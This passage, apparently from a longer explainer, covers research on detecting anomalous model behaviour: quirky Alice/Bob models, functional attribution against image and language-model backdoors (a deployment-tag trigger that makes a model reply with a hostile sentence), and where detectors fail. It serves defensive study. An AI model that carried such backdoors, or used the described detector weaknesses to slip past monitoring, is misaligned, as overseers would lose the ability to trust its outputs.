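The dashes mark a task on which Llama never learned to treat the two groups of names differently, so there was nothing to detect. Llama did learn Bob's rule for city populations and reviews, which makes the detectors' low scores on those tasks more worrying. On populations, the best detector was almost perfect for Mistral but little better than guessing for Llama.

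The best detector also varied by task. When Mistral had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, attribution features with the local outlier factor scored 0.957, while activations with the same scoring rule scored only 0.513. On the populations task, activations scored 0.987 and attribution features 0.909. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks.

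The science questions were accidentally flawed because the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy ones and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. A detector that learned normal processing from true statements could therefore flag every hard question as unusual, whoever was asking. But the population questions had a similar flaw, and detectors still worked on Mistral. EleutherAI's plots suggest that this was because the harmless change in difficulty and the change in processing affected the activations in different directions. In a middle layer of Mistral, Bob-like and Alice-like questions separated along the direction in which the activations varied most, while easy and hard questions separated along another.

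Johnston and colleagues measured how far apart the two kinds of processing were with

S = ‖μ_Alice − μ_Bob‖² / Tr(Σ),

where the μ's are the average activations for each group and Tr(Σ) is the total variance of both groups together. No detector did well when S was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1. An S of 0.01 means that the averages are 1 unit apart in data whose total variance is 100. Ordinary variation can easily hide such a gap from a detector that doesn't know in which direction to look.

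Using several detectors has limited benefit because most of them rely on the same difference. Across tasks and layers, the scores of the Mahalanobis detector on activations had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the local outlier factor and 0.99 with the count of new autoencoder features. Attribution was more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining it with activations brought no improvement.

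Detection improved when the detector also used the unlabelled test questions. The best method of this kind looks for directions in which the test data vary more than the trusted data. Its average AUROC was 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. On Mistral's reviews it reached 0.975, compared with 0.760 for the best detector without test data. EleutherAI notes that Bob has one unusual strategy, so many test questions show the same anomaly. If every anomaly were of a new type, a large collection of test questions might not help. A collection also doesn't help to stop the first theft, because it has to exist before the detector can learn from it.

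Llama is the more capable of the two models, and its anomalies were harder to detect. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Johnston and colleagues mention earlier work in which larger models made detection easier. They think detectors like these may be useful when mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses need better detectors and more realistic tests.

### Nudging the weights

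Adversaries can defeat detectors that read activations by optimising against them. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) instead makes small changes to the model's weights and checks whether its answer on a new input gets better and worse together with its answers on trusted examples. If the model's answers on two photographs of aeroplanes both depend on a part of the network that detects wings, changing that part should affect both answers. If the model calls a photograph an aeroplane only because of a planted checkerboard pattern, that answer should respond differently.

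The method works as follows:

1. Record the model's answer to each trusted example and to the new input, and treat these answers as correct. No one has to know the true answers.
2. Start from the trained weights and take many small random steps. A pull towards good performance on trusted data and another towards the original weights keep the model close to where it began.
3. After each step, record the loss on every trusted example and on the new input. Here the loss measures how far the altered model has moved from the original answer.
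4. Calculate how strongly the losses on the new input move with those on each trusted example, and average the results. A low average suggests unusual processing.

In symbols, the score of a new input x is

score(x) = average over trusted z of Cov[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)],

where ŷ is the model's original answer to x, ℓ is the loss, and the covariance is over the altered weights w. The random steps draw these weights with probability proportional to

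exp(−β L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w\*‖²),

where w\* are the original weights, L is the total loss on trusted data, and β and γ set the strength of the two pulls.

Suppose there is one trusted example and four altered versions of the model, with the following losses.

| Input | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Covariance with trusted | Correlation with trusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
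| Trusted example | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 | | |
| Ordinary new input | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0175 | 0.99 |
| Input with a trigger | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.0200 | 0.32 |

The losses on the ordinary input rise and fall with those on the trusted example. The losses on the input with a trigger mostly don't, but they vary so much that the covariance is slightly higher than for the ordinary input. Keenan and colleagues found that anomalous inputs tend to have unusually variable losses, so by default they use correlation, which divides out the size of the variation.

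For images, averaging the correlations within each class and taking the highest average often works better, because a normal picture of an aeroplane only has to correlate with other pictures of aeroplanes. Another version also lowers the score when the two sets of losses differ in size.

### Why planted behaviour should respond differently

For small changes to the weights, the covariance is approximately

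g(z)ᵀ Σ g(x), with Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹.

Here g(z) and g(x) are gradients (how each loss changes with each weight), I is the identity matrix, and H describes the curvature of the loss on trusted data. A small change to the weights in a sharp direction damages performance on trusted data, while a large change in a flat direction has little effect.

Whoever plants a hidden behaviour wants the model to keep working normally, since ordinary tests would reveal a drop in performance. The behaviour therefore has to use mainly flat directions. If the gradients of trusted examples lay entirely in sharp directions and those of triggered inputs entirely in flat ones, the covariance would be zero.

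The separation does not have to be complete. For example, a model might have two weights, with random changes of variance 1 in the first and variance 4 in the second, which is flatter. If a trusted example has the gradient (1, 0.1), an ordinary input with the gradient (0.9, 0.2) has a correlation of about 0.98 with it. A triggered input with the gradient (0.1, 1) has a correlation of only 0.24, even though both weights affect both losses.

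Keenan and colleagues checked the argument on a network that recognises handwritten digits and, with about 12,500 weights, is small enough to calculate the curvature fully. It took 208 directions to capture 90% of the gradient's squared length for normal images, and 1,605 for triggered images. The theory predicts successful detection when a certain ratio is above 1, a condition this network met narrowly at about 1.15. The derivation assumes a kind of minimum that real networks do not have, and they offer it as geometric intuition for larger models.

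### Results on backdoors

The image tests come from BackdoorBench, a public collection of models with planted backdoors. Keenan and colleagues used seven attacks and four sets of images, and compared defences by their defence effectiveness rating:

rating = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2,

where a negative fall counts as zero. A defence that reduces the attack's success from 98% to 3% and normal accuracy from 93% to 90% scores (0.95 − 0.03 + 1)/2 = 0.96. Doing nothing scores 0.5.

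When 5% of the training images contained the trigger, the best version that judges each image separately had an average rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the next best defence. A comparison with the strongest rival on each set of images shows that this advantage comes largely from consistency.

| Images | Functional attribution | Best rival on these images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.931 |
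| CIFAR-100 | 0.919 | 0.878 |
| Traffic signs | 0.939 | 0.896 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.914 | 0.863 |

No competing method did well on all four. A version that examines all the test images together reached 0.97 overall, probably because triggered images share a mechanism and their losses change together.

When only 0.1% of the training images contained the trigger, the ratings fell to 0.63 for functional attribution and 0.59 for the strongest competing method. Some of this fall may be due to a weaker attack, since a defence can't greatly reduce the success of an attack that seldom works.

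The language model tests used Gemma 2 2B and, for the simplest trigger, Llama 3.1 8B. One backdoor made the model reply with a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a deployment tag. Once the model had learned this well, every detector tested on Gemma had an AUROC above 0.94. A harder backdoor made the model give the same reply when a biography in the prompt implied that the user was a software engineer. Functional attribution had an AUROC of 0.98 on this backdoor, compared with 0.76 for the next best detector and 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. Across all the language model tests, functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.98.

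These figures don't show how many false alarms a user would have to accept. For the image ratings, Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave each detector its best result, which requires knowing which images contain the trigger. For practical use, they suggest setting the threshold to give a chosen false alarm rate on trusted data, such as 5%. At that rate, if one case in 100,000 involved tampering, a detector that caught all tampering would still raise about 5,000 false alarms for each case it caught.

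They also tested a quirky arithmetic model and separated Alice from Bob perfectly. This was the easier form of the test, with two fixed names and questions of the same difficulty in training and testing. Johnston and colleagues' simpler detectors were already close to perfect on several arithmetic tasks. The city population and review tasks on Llama would be a better test of functional attribution.

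### What the method needs

Fifty trusted images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988 on one CIFAR-10 backdoor, and using more than 250 added little. Results were unstable with fewer than 100 random steps but stabilized after about 250, and every version exceeded an AUROC of 0.95 by 500 steps.

A trusted set may contain tampering that nobody noticed. To imitate this, Keenan and colleagues added triggered images to the trusted set. When these made up 1% of it, the AUROC of the simple average fell only from 0.984 to 0.979, but at 5% it fell to 0.931. The AUROC of the version that compares classes fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878, probably because the triggered images all end up in one class. Adding images with a different trigger had almost no effect, so in this test, at least, overlooking one kind of tampering did not make the detector miss another.

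The method is slow because it reruns the model after every step. The times below are for one H100, a powerful data-centre chip.

| Model | Time per input | Time for a faster detector |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier | 0.12 seconds | 0.003 seconds |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12 seconds | About 0.1 seconds |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26 seconds | — |

Checking ten million cases at 26 seconds each would take one chip more than eight years. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a fast detector first and checking only the cases it flags. If it flags 1% of the cases, the slow check takes about a month. The combination can catch only what the fast detector flags, so the fast detector's threshold has to be low. Nobody knows yet whether the method works as well on much larger models.

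### How a backdoor differs from a hidden change

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center recommended backdoors as a test for mechanistic anomaly detection because they are easy to create, even in tiny models, and researchers know which inputs should be flagged. Any good method should detect them. The center also called the test much more artificial than telling whether a diamond is really there or the camera has been tampered with. Failing to detect backdoors is therefore strong evidence against a method, while detecting them is weaker evidence for it.

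An attacker trains a backdoor into the model separately from its normal work, but the vault's predictor may have no separate mechanism for tampering. If a robber hangs up a screen showing a film of the diamond, the predictor may predict the image with the same weights it uses for a real diamond. Disturbing those weights would then make both forecasts worse, and the correlation could stay high. The argument about flat directions gives no reason to expect a low score in this case.

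A harmless new defence could get a low score for the opposite reason. If the predictor needs certain weights only to work out how a new kind of lock behaves, those weights make no difference on trusted nights, so they too lie in flat directions. Functional attribution responds to harmless novelty. When Keenan and colleagues showed photographs of house numbers to a model trained on animals and vehicles, these images formed groups separate from all the others. On a standard test of unfamiliar images, the method's AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90, close to existing detectors but below the best of them.

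In most of the backdoor tests, normal inputs resembled the trusted set, so a detector could flag everything new and still do well. Johnston and colleagues' detectors had to accept harder questions and new names while rejecting Bob's rule. That makes their test more like the vault and may partly explain the detectors' lower scores. In Keenan and colleagues' results for a language model with two backdoors, the two kinds of triggered prompt separated from each other as well as from normal prompts. This is hopeful because people might be able to use such differences to sort alarms into groups and investigate a few from each.

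Backdoors also need a trigger in the input, which people may be unable to see. WaNet, for example, bends an image very slightly. Functional attribution had a rating of about 0.91 against WaNet on CIFAR-10, so it can respond to evidence that a person would miss, as case (iii) requires.

In case (i), there is nothing like a trigger. The predictor gets the same input on a night of tampering as on a quiet night, so its loss is also the same on both nights after any given change to the weights. Every detector in these experiments would therefore give both nights the same score, apart from any randomness in the detector itself.

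### Closer tests that nobody seems to have run

The Alignment Research Center also suggested testing detectors on mechanisms that a language model already has, instead of planting one. A model may write a wrong answer for a character in a story because it can't produce the right one, or because it predicts that the character wouldn't know it. A model may also output that at least one of two statements is true because it represents the first as true, or because it represents the second as true. Researchers would fit a detector to many cases of one mechanism and test it on cases of the other. It is harder to establish which mechanism the model used in each case than it is with a backdoor, where this is obvious.

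Christiano proposed three small artificial worlds that resemble the vault more closely. In the first, a robot moves around a grid containing walls, rocks of different weights and colours, and a diamond on a pressure plate. Two cameras record the colour of whatever is in front of them, and the plate measures the weight on it. After 200 steps, a robber becomes active and tries to push the diamond off the edge of the grid. A model learns to predict all the readings from the starting position and the robot's actions.

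The readings can look right because the diamond stayed in place, or because diamond-coloured objects ended up in front of the cameras and an object of the right weight on the plate. A detector that distinguished these cases would let people choose plans that trap the robber and reject plans that fake the readings.

The second world is the Game of Life grid in which two separate gliders can set off two sensors with the same timing as a single glider. An agent adds gliders at the edge of the grid, and people want it to clear a path and send one glider past both sensors. In the third world, a program turns 10,000 bits into a picture, and a network detects whether there is a square in the middle. The network usually responds because the program drew a square, but sometimes four unrelated lines happen to form one.

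A few sensor readings are probably too little for a model to learn how the two grid worlds work, so the center would also train it to predict the full grid, but pretend that people cannot read that part of its output. The center expects these worlds to be easy cases of ELK, because imitating a person is unlikely to be simpler than reporting the truth. Solving them with MAD looked harder, and the center thought a solution would probably carry over to more difficult cases.

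Tests with gliders could reveal a weakness in functional attribution that tests with backdoors do not. The Game of Life applies the same rules to every cell, so a model might use the same weights to predict the motion of one glider or two. If so, changing those weights would affect both predictions in similar ways, and functional attribution might miss the difference. A detector that reads activations could still detect that the second glider follows an unfamiliar path.

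No published experiment appears to have used any of the three worlds. The diamond programs that Roger and colleagues wrote in 2023 have a plot similar to that of the grid with the robber, but they are short texts, and several of the techniques tested on them also trained on untrusted cases.

*What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) describes a related experiment in PokeWorld, a simulation where models learn to predict what happens when something pushes an object. The objects look identical, but their mass, drag and stiffness change from one episode to the next. The researchers varied which sensor readings each model received and which it had to predict. They then tested whether a simple probe could read each hidden property from the model's internal state, and whether the model's forecasts depended on that property.

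The study is about physics, not tampering, but its findings are relevant to building the robber's grid. The readings a model had to predict affected which hidden properties a probe could find. Whether a simple probe can find a property also doesn't show whether the model's forecasts depend on it. If a detector missed a fake diamond on the plate, researchers would first have to check whether the model's forecasts depended on the fake's weight.
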